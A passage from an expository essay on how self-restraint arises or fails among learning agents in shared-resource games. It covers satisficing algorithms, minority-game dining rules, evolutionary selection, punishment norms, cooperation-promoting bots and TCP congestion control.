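Low starting aspirations can trap the agents in mutual greed. If both agents start with an aspiration of 15.5 and take 4, their payoff of 16 satisfies them at once, and they stay greedy permanently. Aspirations that start above 20 are safer. No outcome satisfies the agents at first, so they try everything, and their aspirations drift down until mutual restraint satisfies them but mutual greed still does not.

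Fast adjustment causes a different problem. With h = 0.1 and a starting aspiration of 17, two agents that begin by taking 4 reach mutual restraint only one time in three. Otherwise one of them takes 3 alone, and the payoff of 15 lowers its aspiration to about 15.1. When it goes back to 4, it is satisfied with 16. The two can switch to 3 together only if both are disappointed at the same time, and from then on they never are. They take turns exploiting each other indefinitely and earn 16.75 each on average.

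Karandikar and colleagues also add occasional random shocks to aspirations, which can move agents out of mutual greed. Suppose a shock raises one agent's aspiration from 16 to 17. That agent starts trying 3, so its rival earns 20 and comes to expect more than 16 as well. Mutual greed now pays less than either agent expects, and both begin to search. An upward shock can also interrupt mutual restraint, but agents that adjust slowly usually return to it.

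Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks to them are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. The theorem covers a class of two-player, two-action games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and some coordination games. Napel (2002) applied aspiration learning to ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. There, whether equal splits, unequal splits or both survive in the long run depends on how the shocks disturb aspirations.

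The theorem also assumes that the same two agents meet repeatedly. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a large population whose members meet new partners every period. If agents respond strongly enough to disappointment, some cooperation survives, but always among less than half the population.

### More agents and more choices

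*Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters, 2001) found that satisficers can learn to cooperate under a broad range of conditions, and that high starting aspirations work well. Stimpson and Goodrich then extended the game to more agents and more actions. Each agent divides M units between a private goal and a group goal. Everyone earns 1 if all give everything to the group, and 0 if nobody gives anything, but each agent always earns more by giving less.

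Pairs of satisficers did very well in simulations, with average payoffs close to 1 when they had few options. The average fell somewhat as the number of options grew, mostly because the agents settled for outcomes just short of full cooperation. Larger groups did much worse. With ten agents and a moderate number of options, the average approached 0.5, which is what agents would get by choosing at random.

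The agents find full cooperation by chance, which is why group size matters so much. Two agents with 11 options each will both give everything in one out of 121 random rounds, on average. Ten agents with only two options each will do so in one out of 1,024. They need to find full cooperation before their aspirations fall so far that a worse outcome satisfies them, so a larger group has to adjust its aspirations more slowly.

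Still, the alternatives did worse. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from past rewards. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) report that two Q-learners cooperated about 40% of the time and ten about 20%. Stimpson and Goodrich also considered agents that predict what the others will give and then usually choose the action with the highest payoff. Five of these agents had an average payoff of 0.012.

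Satisficers need starting aspirations that are both high and similar to one another. Crandall and Goodrich had each agent estimate its highest possible payoff during a trial period, and the periods differed in length. Groups of three agents with three options each then averaged only about 0.85.

### When the other agent is greedy

In the two-action harvest game, a satisficer that lowers its aspiration still avoids exploitation by a rival that always takes 4. Against this rival, the satisficer earns 16 by taking 4 and 15 by taking 3, so an aspiration of 17 is out of reach and begins to fall. Once it drops below 16, taking 4 is good enough but taking 3 is not, so the satisficer settles on 4 and earns 16, as a greedy agent would. Its aspiration never falls as low as 15, because it is a weighted average of its starting level and payoffs of at least 15.

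With more options, the satisficer can settle too early. In Stimpson and Goodrich's game, giving nothing is the best reply to rivals that give nothing. As the aspiration falls, there is a period in which only this reply is good enough. If the agent doesn't happen to try it in time, giving one unit becomes acceptable too, and the agent may go on giving one unit for ever. Stimpson and Goodrich prove that the period lasts at least

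T = ln((M − 1)/M)/ln h − 1

rounds, and that the agent finds the best reply with a probability of at least

1 − (M/(M + 1))^T

provided its aspiration starts no lower than the payoff from mutual greed. With M = 10, this guarantees a probability of nearly 60% at h = 0.99 and more than 99.99% at h = 0.999. The slower agent takes about ten times as long to learn.

A cleverer rival can exploit the satisficer by first raising its aspiration, which Crandall and Goodrich call pumping. In the harvest game with h = 0.9, suppose both agents are taking 4 and the rival takes 3 for one round. The satisficer earns 20, and its aspiration rises from 16 to 16.4. When the rival goes back to 4, the satisficer's payoff of 16 falls below its aspiration, so it starts trying 3. The rival gives up 1 in the round when it takes 3, then gains 4 each time the satisficer takes 3. The satisficer still averages about 16,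 because the occasional 20 makes up for the 15s it earns when it takes 3 and the rival takes 4.

Pumping can do more damage in other games. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's examples, a satisficer can guarantee itself at least 2 with a safe action, while its other action pays either 4 or −9. A rival that can see the satisficer's aspiration and next move pumps it until it tries the risky action, then makes sure it gets −9. Adjusting the aspiration more slowly reduces the loss in this game but does not protect the satisficer in every game. If it also has an action that pays 1.8 or less, enough pumping can eventually lead it to settle for that payoff.

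Their remedy is a modified algorithm called SALT, which resets its target from time to time and learns which targets led to good payoffs. If it resets to a low enough target, it plays only the action with the best guaranteed payoff until the next reset. Crandall and Goodrich prove that its long-run average will be at least close to that guaranteed payoff, whatever the other agents do. The guaranteed payoff is 16 in the two-action harvest game but no more than zero in the full game, so the result gives an agent no protection there.

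Crandall and Goodrich also ran contests in which algorithms that earned more became more common. They started with equal numbers of SALT agents, simple satisficers and three kinds of learner that aim for best replies or low regret. After 1,000 generations of the prisoner's dilemma, simple satisficers made up 84% of the population and SALT agents the other 16%. Much of satisficers' success comes from their encounters with each other. In randomly generated games, SALT could invade a population of one regret-minimising algorithm only if SALT agents met each other in at least about 10% of encounters.

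### Learning with people

An agent can also use an aspiration level to choose between whole strategies. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested one such algorithm, S++, in *Cooperating with machines*. Its strategies include ones that propose a split and punish departures from it, a cautious one that protects its guaranteed payoff, and one that learns a best reply. S++ sets aside strategies whose predicted payoff falls short of its aspiration and picks from the rest by a satisficing rule. It follows its choice for several rounds, then updates the aspiration.

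Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game, using six measures and three lengths of game. S++ came first or second every time. In the game of Chicken, it first tries to bully a copy of itself and turns to fair strategies only when this fails. It also keeps exploiting partners that give in.

S++ did less well with people. In the first study, a person paired with S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers then let players send each other messages from a fixed list, and extended the algorithm to send and respond to them. In the final study, which had 66 participants and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm. Two copies of the algorithm cooperated more reliably than either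 of these pairings. People sometimes broke their promises or abandoned cooperation that was working, which the algorithm rarely did.

### Crowded opportunities

With some shared opportunities, agents can't choose how much to take, only where to go. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described 100 people who would each like to spend Thursday evening at the El Farol bar, which has only 60 seats. If they all reason alike, they either all go and overcrowd the bar or all stay away and leave it empty.

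The minority game is a simpler version in which an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, and those in the smaller group win. With 2,001 agents, at most 1,000 can win in any round, and about 983 win on average if everyone tosses a coin. Agents that learn from experience can do much worse. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* that when learners react too strongly to recent results, a sizeable share of them move together. The imbalance between the groups then grows in proportion to the number of agents, rather than to its square root as it does with coin-tossing.

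In *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011) propose a rule that limits how many agents move. They imagine a town with two restaurants and 2M + 1 diners, who all learn each day how many people went to each restaurant. Suppose M − Δ went to the quieter restaurant and M + Δ + 1 to the crowded one. Those at the quieter one return the next day. Each diner at the crowded one switches with a small probability, chosen so that slightly more than Δ of them move on average.

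For example, if 2,001 diners split 980 to 1,021, Δ is 20 and each of the 1,021 switches with a probability of about 2%. About 20 people move, give or take four or five, so the next split is nearly even. In general, the imbalance shrinks to about its square root each day. Even among a million diners, an initial imbalance of 500 falls below ten in about two days.

### Why one diner cannot expect to gain

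Dhar and colleagues set the switching probability so that a diner at the crowded restaurant does equally well by staying or moving. For example, Δ is 1 when the split is 999 to 1,002. A diner among the 1,002 who stays will win the next day if at least two of the others leave, while one who moves will win only if none of the others do. If exactly one other leaves, the diner loses either way, because whichever restaurant they choose will have the majority.

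In a large population, the number of others who leave follows a Poisson distribution with some mean μ. Staying and moving are equally good when

1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = e^(−μ)

which gives μ = 1.146. Each choice then wins with a probability of about 32%. A diner at the quieter restaurant has a 68% chance of winning again by staying and only an 11% chance by moving, so following the rule is clearly best there. For larger imbalances, both groups' chances approach one half.

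The rule breaks down when the split is as even as possible, at 1,000 to 1,001. If the winners stay and some of the losers move, each loser would rather let the others move, because a loser who moves is sure to be in the majority, while one who stays wins if anyone else leaves. If nobody moves, the same 1,000 people win every day, which is efficient but very unfair. Dhar and colleagues prove that no low rate of switching removes the incentive to deviate for both groups at once.

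They avoid this with a reset in which every agent, winners included, switches with a small probability. In one of their simulations with 2,001 agents, about 32 would switch at each reset, leaving the split a few agents away from even. Smaller resets waste less but keep agents in the same restaurant for longer. Agents could also agree to keep a nearly even split for a fixed number of days before each reset. Dhar and colleagues note that their model cannot determine the best arrangement, because that depends on how much the agents care about fairness.

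### Why this rule resists greed and a harvest cap does not

An agent in the harvest game gains by breaking a cap of 3, and its rival loses. A diner who switches too eagerly to the quieter restaurant risks making it the crowded one and losing along with everyone else there. The cap stops each agent well short of its best reply, whereas the dining rule limits movement to the point where one more person would gain nothing by moving, so the diners aren't showing restraint in the strict sense of taking less than would be best for themselves.

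Such a rule is possible because self-interest and good use of the opportunity nearly coincide in the minority game. A split of 1,000 to 1,001 gives the largest possible number of winners. It is also a Nash equilibrium, since a loser who switches restaurants makes the other one crowded and still loses. Greedy agents waste the opportunity by crowding into the same restaurant, and a rule that prevents this doesn't reduce their payoffs. In the harvest game, they waste it because each earns more by taking more. A rule for that game would have to let each agent take 4 if no agent is to gain by breaking it in a single round.

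The protection has limits even among diners. Dhar and colleagues' calculation covers one diner who thinks only about the next day while everyone else follows the rule. Even then, a diner at the crowded restaurant is indifferent about following the rule, because it brings no immediate reward. Enough impatient diners can also keep the split from evening out. If about 45 of the 2,001 tossed a coin whenever the split became nearly even, the squared imbalance would stay at roughly 2% or more of its level when everyone tosses a coin, however careful the rest were.

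A few agents that always choose the same side can raise the average rate of winning. Liaw (2008), in *Maximise Global Gain in the Minority Game*, simulated 10,001 agents that each had two strategies for predicting the winning side from the last eight results. When all of them used whichever strategy had the better record, they won less often than if they had chosen at random. When 3.5% of them always chose the same side, the others gradually adapted to them, and the average rate of winning rose close to its maximum of one half. In the long run, the agents that never switched sides won at least as often as the others.

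Liaw suggests applying this to Taiwan's two north–south motorways, where a few per cent of drivers could take the same road every time. The right percentage depends on how many strategies drivers have and how much of the past they take into account.

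## Whether competition drives restrained agents out

An agent that learns from its own payoffs can settle for a modest income, but it may not survive competition for long. Firms that earn too little close, animals that feed badly leave few offspring, and people stop copying habits that seem to fail. In the harvest game, an agent that takes 3 earns 13.5 while its greedy rival earns 20.25. As this gap suggests, selection often removes restraint. But it can also favour agents that take even more than greedy ones, and it can protect restraint where agents punish overuse or mostly interact with others like themselves.

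### The market-selection argument

Economists first used this reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit against the objection that managers don't calculate as the theory supposes. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that predictions about firms need not depend on what managers intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic later, even though none of the travellers planned their route. Similarly, firms that happen to suit market conditions survive, and other firms copy whatever the successful ones have in common.

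Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, also defended profit maximisation, and gave little weight to what managers said about their own decisions. He compared asking them to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. Economists associate him with a stronger claim than Alchian's, that natural selection favours firms that maximise profit over firms that do anything else. A maximising firm has more earnings to reinvest and attracts investors more easily, so it should grow by taking business from the rest.

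Alchian's version leaves more room for restraint. He held that a firm can survive on a positive profit even if it isn't the largest possible. If an agent in the harvest game needs 10 per round to stay in business, a restrained agent that earns 13.5 survives alongside its greedy rival. If agents need 14, the restrained agent fails, although two greedy agents would both survive on 16 each. If they need 17, two restrained agents can both survive, on 18 each, and two greedy agents can't both survive, but the restrained agents lose this advantage once a greedy one arrives.

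Selection also changes the market conditions that determine which agents succeed. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* examines an economy in which prices move as some firms grow and others shrink, so a firm's success today may not last. A greedy agent that earns 20.25 when competing with a restrained agent will earn only 16 once another greedy agent replaces the restrained one.

### Why imitation can be worse than greed

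Alchian remarked that what counts is a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) showed that this undermines the case for profit maximisation when firms are large enough to affect each other's profits. Suppose two greedy agents each take 4 and earn 16. If one raises its take to 5, it earns 15 and its rival earns 12. This behaviour, which Schaffer calls spiteful, makes the agent less likely to survive than before, but it harms the rival more, so the agent is now more likely to survive than its rival.

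Imitation has the same effect. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous round and occasionally try something at random. In the harvest game, two such agents that start at the joint optimum might go through these steps:

| Both take | One tries | It earns | The other earns | Both earn after the other copies it |
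|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The agent that takes more always earns more than the other, because both get the same value per unit. So the other agent copies the second and third experiments, even though they lower the experimenter's own income. The process stops at 6 each, where a unit is worth nothing. If one agent then cuts back to 5, it earns 5 and the other earns 6. The agent that cut back therefore copies its rival and returns to 6, even though both then earn nothing again.

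Economists call this end point the Walrasian outcome. In a market, it occurs when every firm ignores its own influence on the price. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result from markets to a broader class of games that includes shared resources. He proved that a single well-chosen experiment can start the agents moving toward the Walrasian outcome, but no single experiment can move them away from it. As experiments become rarer, the agents therefore spend nearly all their time there. In the harvest game, ten imitators end up taking 1.2 units each, slightly more than greedy agents would, and earn nothing.

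Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that the theory's prediction fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. In theory, the firms then spend some of their time at every outcome in which they all choose the same amount. Yet when Apesteguia and colleagues ran laboratory markets, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well. People may not keep imitating, though. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that subjects were attracted to imitation at first but moved away from it as they learned.

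The pressure toward spite also depends on how many competitors an agent can hurt. In these examples, everyone competes over one resource. Suppose instead that N agents meet in random pairs, each pair has its own resource, and agents with higher average earnings multiply. Hurting a partner now lowers the income of only one competitor out of N − 1. Selection then works as if each agent put a weight of −1/(N − 1) on its partner's payoff, and the stable harvest is

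12/(3 − 1/(N − 1))

This is 6 for two agents, about 4.15 for ten and about 4.01 for a hundred. In a large population that pairs off at random, selection leads to ordinary greed, which is less wasteful than spite, but restrained agents still lose.

### A norm with enforcers

Many communities share forests, pastures and fisheries for generations without ruining them. In *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, Sethi and Somanathan (1996) ask how restraint could last if people drop any behaviour that earns them little. They suggest that some users punish those who take too much, as lobster fishermen in Maine do when they secretly destroy an intruder's equipment. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so a greedy agent would leave it to others.

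Their model has three types of user. Defectors take a large harvest. Cooperators take a small one and punish nobody. Enforcers also take a small harvest, and each of them pays a cost g to inflict a loss f on each defector. With n users, of whom a share s_D are defectors and a share s_E are enforcers, the payoffs are:

| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | small harvest × value of a unit |
| Defector | large harvest × value of a unit − s_E·n·f |
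| Enforcer | small harvest × value of a unit − s_D·n·g |

Each type then grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average, a rule called the replicator dynamics.

In a ten-user example of the harvest game, the small harvest is 0.6, each user's share of the joint optimum, and the large one is 1.09, the greedy equilibrium. When almost everyone holds back, a unit is worth 6, so a cooperator earns 3.6 and a defector earns 6.55 before punishment. Defectors therefore do worse than cooperators only if punishment reduces their payoff by more than 2.95. This requires enforcers to make up more than 59% of the group when f = 0.5, or more than 29% when f = 1. If f is below about 0.29, even a group made up entirely of enforcers can't deter defectors.

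Enforcers earn less than cooperators as long as there are defectors to punish, but enforcement costs less as defectors become rarer. If the group starts with enough enforcers, the defectors die out before the enforcers have declined very far, and from then on enforcers and cooperators earn the same. Sethi and Somanathan prove that a range of mixtures of cooperators and enforcers is stable in this sense. The cost g doesn't affect which mixtures are stable, but it does affect how large an invasion of defectors the group can withstand.

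A population of defectors is also stable, whatever the values of f and g, because a few enforcers would bear the cost of punishing nearly everyone without deterring anyone. Whether a community ends up with restraint therefore depends on where it starts. Sethi and Somanathan think this fits the evidence better than repeated-game theory, which allows many outcomes, because real communities that cooperate tend to keep doing so and those that stop seldom recover.

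A norm that nobody breaks could still gradually disappear, because nothing then prevents the number of enforcers from drifting down. Sethi and Somanathan tested this with a numerical example in which newcomers, who could be cooperators, enforcers or defectors, keep replacing a small part of the population. When the newcomers were split equally among the three types, the group settled at about 56% cooperators and 44% enforcers, with fewer than 1% defectors. The same settings also allowed a second stable state in which at least 88% were defectors. If all the newcomers are defectors, the norm eventually fails.

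### How the norm collapses

Suppose the ten users have f = 0.5 and 70% of them are enforcers, so a defector loses 3.5 to punishment. Now suppose the price of the resource rises and both the small and the large harvest adjust to it. A defector's advantage grows with the square of the first unit's value. At a value of 12 the advantage is 2.95, and it reaches 3.5 at about 13.1. The group's behaviour doesn't change until that point. Above it, defectors earn the most, and as they multiply, enforcement becomes more expensive and enforcers decline. If the price later falls to its old level, restraint doesn't return, because too few enforcers are left. Once the first unit is worth more than about 15.6, no mixture of cooperators and enforcers is stable.

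A better harvesting tool can have the same effect as a higher price. Sanctions can also weaken. In a village, much of the punishment for overuse is disapproval or exclusion from local events, which hurts less once people can find work and company elsewhere. Sanctions may also weaken as the number of users grows, because users become more anonymous.

In the full model, the resource is a stock that grows back, and users take more when there is more of it. Sethi and Somanathan show that if a population of defectors can sustain some level of stock, a restrained population can sustain a higher one. Some resources can't survive defectors. The danger is greatest where harvesting is still profitable when the stock is too small to recover, because the resource can then go extinct if the norm of restraint collapses. Where harvesting becomes unprofitable before that point, the stock shrinks but survives.

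The forests of Kumaun in northern India illustrate the model. Before the British conquest in 1815, villages controlled nearly all the forest, with recognised boundaries and customary limits on use. Between 1911 and 1917 the colonial government took over large areas to supply timber for railways, and villagers responded with protests and huge fires. In 1925 the alarmed government opened the oak forests to every resident of Kumaun. Villages could no longer keep others out, and the law now supported people who broke the old customs. Deforestation over the next five years was faster than ever before. By 1931 the conservator of forests wrote that "the oak is melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator". The history fits the model, but the government had changed several things at once, so the loss of sanctions may not have been solely responsible.

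The SES Library, a collection of models at Arizona State University, includes a version of the model with eight users. With a punishment of 0.5, cooperators and enforcers die out and the stock falls sharply. At some point as the punishment rises from 0.5 toward 7, cooperators and enforcers replace the defectors instead, and the stock falls only slightly.

### Meeting one's own kind

Restraint can also survive without punishment if restrained agents mostly meet each other. Biologists call this assortment. Suppose restrained agents are rare in the harvest game, and each of them meets its own kind with probability a, earning 18 when it does and 13.5 when it doesn't. Nearly all greedy agents meet other greedy agents and earn 16, so the restrained type spreads if

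18a + 13.5(1 − a) > 16

which requires a to be above 5/9, or about 56%. Once restrained agents are the majority, they can resist a few greedy intruders with slightly less assortment, about 53%. Without any assortment, a rare restrained agent meets almost nobody of its own kind and disappears.

These figures assume that greedy agents notice restraint and take 4.5. If they can't tell which kind of agent they have met and always take 4, a restrained agent earns 15 against them, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

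Milder restraint can spread even more easily. Suppose everyone takes 4 except a few agents who take 3.9 and meet their own kind a quarter of the time. Those few earn 16.38 with each other and 15.99 with everyone else, for an average of about 16.09, just above the 16 that the others earn. An agent loses almost nothing by taking slightly less, but gains noticeably when its partner does the same. If the others respond to the smaller harvest, however, even these slightly restrained agents must meet their own kind more than a third of the time.

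Alger and Weibull proved a general result of this kind in 2013 for large populations whose members can't see each other's objectives. Under certain conditions, selection favours their mixture of greed and Kantian reasoning, with the weight κ equal to the degree of assortment, a. An objective that makes an agent behave differently isn't stable against it. In the harvest game, the stable harvest is therefore 12/(3 + a), which is 4 with random encounters, 3.69 when a is a quarter and 3.43 when a is a half. Agents reach the joint optimum of 3 only if they always meet their own kind. The level of restraint that evolves depends on who meets whom, which the designer of a single agent usually can't control.

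In nature, assortment often arises because offspring stay near their parents. Ecologists have long debated whether this could produce "prudent" predators that leave enough prey to sustain themselves. A voracious predator outcompetes its neighbours, but if its descendants can't move away, they inherit the patch it has stripped. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this in plates of small wells containing bacteria and a virus that kills them. Less aggressive viruses evolved when the organisms could spread only to nearby wells, but aggressive viruses took over when the organisms could spread across the whole plate, because those viruses could always reach fresh bacteria.

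### Extortion and generosity

When the same two agents meet repeatedly, the agent that wins each pairing may still lose out in the population as a whole. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix a relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the rival does. The strategies look back only one round. In the version of the harvest game where agents can take only 3 or 4, here is one extortionate strategy and one generous strategy:

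| What happened in the last round | Extortionate agent takes 3 with probability | Generous agent takes 3 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both took 3 | 7/9 | 1 |
| It took 3 and the rival took 4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| It took 4 and the rival took 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both took 4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Over many rounds, the extortionate agent's gain above 16, the payoff from mutual greed, is always twice its rival's. The rival can raise its own income only by raising the extortioner's even more. If it learns to maximise its own payoff, it ends up always taking 3, which earns it 17.25 and the extortioner 18.5. The generous agent instead keeps its own shortfall from 18 at twice its rival's, so it never earns more than its rival.

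Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that generous strategies nevertheless do better in large populations. The reason is visible in the average payoffs when these two types and an agent that always takes 4 meet each other:

| Earnings of | Against always 4 | Against extortionate | Against generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 16 | 16 | 16.89 |
| Extortionate | 16 | 16 | 17.33 |
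| Generous | 15.78 | 16.67 | 18 |

When an extortioner meets a generous agent, the extortioner earns 17.33 and the generous agent earns 16.67. But two extortioners do badly together, while two generous agents earn 18 each. An agent therefore earns more by being generous, whichever of the two types its partner is. If every agent meets every other, generous agents earn more on average than extortioners in populations of more than three. With only two agents, the extortioner wins, for the same reason that spite does.

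Generous agents still can't spread from small numbers in a population that always takes 4, because they earn 15.78 there instead of 16. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 2013 that extortioners can make it possible for them to spread. An extortioner among greedy agents earns 16, the same as everyone else, so extortioners can become common by chance. A generous agent among extortioners earns 16.67, more than the 16 that extortioners earn with each other.

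### Artificial agents among evolving players

Someone who wants a population to become more restrained could try adding agents with a fixed rule and letting the others adapt. Hintze and Adami simulated this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), using a public goods game in which restraint means contributing to a common pool. Each player in a group of five can contribute 1 or keep it. The game multiplies the contributions by m and divides the result equally among the five. A contributor gets back m/5 of its own contribution, so a greedy player contributes only if m is at least 5, although everyone is better off if all contribute whenever m is above 1.

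The simulation had 1,024 players, each with a probability of contributing that could mutate. Players who earned more left more descendants. Hintze and Adami ran the simulation 100 times for each setting, for 10,000 generations each time. They replaced some of each player's partners with artificial agents and compared three rules for those agents.

In the first version the agents always contributed. This raised total contributions but did not change the players' behaviour, because a player receives its share of the agents' contributions whether or not it contributes. A player therefore still gained by keeping its own 1 unless m was at least 5.

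In the second version, each player controlled how often the agents around it contributed. The players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money. According to *Study asks*, Michigan State University's summary of the work, this "made the situation worse". In the 2024 preprint, however, players began to contribute at the same value of m as before, so they had not become less willing to contribute themselves.

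In the third version the agents copied the player. If a share v of the other members of a group of n are mimics, a player that contributes brings in v(n − 1) further contributions on average. Contributing then pays when

m ≥ n/(1 + v(n − 1))

In groups of five, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of the others are mimics and to 1.67 when half are. If all of them are mimics, the dilemma disappears. The simulations closely matched the formula. Mimicry works like assortment, because a player that contributes ends up among other contributors. It also makes the Kantian assumption true for some of the player's partners, since the mimics do whatever the player does.

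The result depends on agents that copy perfectly within the same round, and the "players" were simulated probabilities rather than people. *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of three human participants and a bot repeatedly played a public goods game. The researchers told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI, and concluded that cooperation depended on behaviour rather than on this label.

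When players interact only with their neighbours, more artificial agents aren't always better. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models players on a network who copy successful neighbours, with bots scattered among them. In its main example, each player has four neighbours, and cooperating costs a player 2/7 of the benefit it gives. Without bots, selection works against cooperation. By the paper's formula, selection favours cooperation once bots that reward cooperators and give defectors nothing make up about 5% of the network. Bots that do nothing have the same effect at about 17%, because they keep cooperators and defectors apart and leave each player with fewer neighbours.

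In Fu and colleagues' simulations, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Above that share, the bots made it harder for cooperators to form clusters and spread. Hintze and Adami found no such peak, because their players mix freely and every additional mimic strengthens the incentive to contribute.

In both models, the artificial agents are never replaced for earning too little, so they are exempt from the competition that shapes everyone else. A mimic that contributes recovers only m/5 of its contribution, so when m is below 5, its owner would earn more by running an agent that keeps the money and benefits from other people's mimics. Hintze and Adami propose mimicry as a rule that governments could impose. Without such a rule, owners would have the same reason to abandon mimicry as greedy agents have to overharvest.

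## Internet congestion control: a self-limiting rule in daily use

Internet traffic offers a large test of whether owners abandon self-limiting rules that cost them money. Computers that send data share links of limited capacity, and since the late 1980s most of them have run software that slows down when a link gets crowded. An owner who replaces that software can often take more of the link, leaving less for others. Some large companies have changed theirs, but most senders still slow down when a link is crowded.

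### The collapse of 1986

Computers send data in packets, and each router on the way keeps packets in a queue until the next link is free. *Dynamics of TCP*, a textbook chapter, explains that routers conventionally send packets in order of arrival and drop any that reach a full queue, a practice called tail-drop. Most software uses a protocol called TCP for reliable delivery. Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and if an acknowledgement takes too long, the sender assumes the packet is lost and resends it.

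In October 1986, the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The Internet had about 10,000 users at the time, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to the senders' software. The standard timer for resending packets worked only up to about 30% of the network's capacity. Above that, senders resent packets that were still waiting in a queue, and the duplicates made the queues longer. In a revision later that year, Jacobson and Karels (1988) wrote that routers commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets.

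Van Jacobson and Mike Karels fixed the timer and gave each sender a window, a limit on how many unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. In "slow start", a new connection begins with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip, the time a packet and its acknowledgement take. Once the window nears a size that seems safe, the sender adds only one packet per round trip. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and halves the window it aims for.

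Jacobson tested the halving rule with four senders on a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets they sent were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. One sender got 8 kilobytes per second and another got 0.5. With the rule, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole link. Two senders got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5, which Jacobson attributed to older software at the receiving end.

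Parts of this remedy involve no sacrifice. In a separate test on a link with 20 kilobytes per second available, a single sender achieved 7 kilobytes per second without slow start and 16 with it, because slow start kept it from flooding the link with packets that it then had to resend. A greedy sender would adopt slow start for its own benefit. Halving the window does involve a sacrifice, because much of the capacity a sender gives up goes to the others.

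### How two senders reach equal shares

In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) explained why a rule of this kind works. They assumed that senders learn only whether the link is overloaded, not its capacity, how many others are using it, or how much the others send.

Suppose two senders share a link that starts dropping packets when together they have more than 20 in transit. One starts with a window of 14 packets and the other with 2. Each adds one packet to its window per round trip and halves the window after a loss.

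| Round trip | First sender | Second sender | Total | Gap | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 12 | Both add 1 per round trip |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 22 | 12 | Loss, so both halve |
| 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 6 | Both add 1 per round trip |
| 10 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 21 | 6 | Loss, so both halve |
| 11 | 6.75 | 3.75 | 10.5 | 3 | Both add 1 per round trip |
| 16 | 11.75 | 8.75 | 20.5 | 3 | Loss, so both halve |
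| 17 | 5.88 | 4.38 | 10.25 | 1.5 | Both add 1 per round trip |

Adding the same amount to both windows leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both windows halves the gap. After a few losses the senders have nearly equal shares. If they instead subtracted a fixed amount after a loss, the gap would stay at 12. If they multiplied their windows both to grow and to shrink, the first sender would always have seven times as much as the second.

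Chiu and Jain measured fairness by the index

(Σx_i)² / (nΣx_i²)

which is 1 when all n senders have equal shares and 1/n when one has everything. In the example it rises from 0.64 to above 0.97 after three losses. They proved that among rules in which a sender's next window is a constant plus a multiple of its current one, the decrease must be purely proportional and the increase must include a fixed amount. Other rules either fail to bring senders to equal shares and full use from every starting point, or need information that the senders lack.

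The total in the table swings between about 10 and just over 20, but this doesn't necessarily waste capacity. If 10 packets in transit are enough to keep the link busy, the rest wait in the router's queue, and halving the total mostly empties the queue.

A cap in the harvest game has to change whenever agents join or the resource becomes less productive, but these senders find their shares by trial, and when one leaves, the other soon takes up the spare capacity. The proof assumes that all senders learn of congestion at the same moment, and Chiu and Jain warned that convergence isn't guaranteed when signals arrive at very different times. In practice, senders with shorter round trips usually get more capacity, because they raise their windows more often.

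### What a greedy sender gains

If one of the two senders cuts its window by only an eighth after a loss while the other still halves, the greedy sender's window ends up cycling between about 14 and 16 and the other's between 2 and 4. The greedy sender gets roughly five-sixths of the link. If both cut by an eighth, they return to equal shares, but the queue stays nearly full and losses come about four times as often as when both halve. As in the harvest game, each sender gains by being greedier, but both are worse off when both are greedy.

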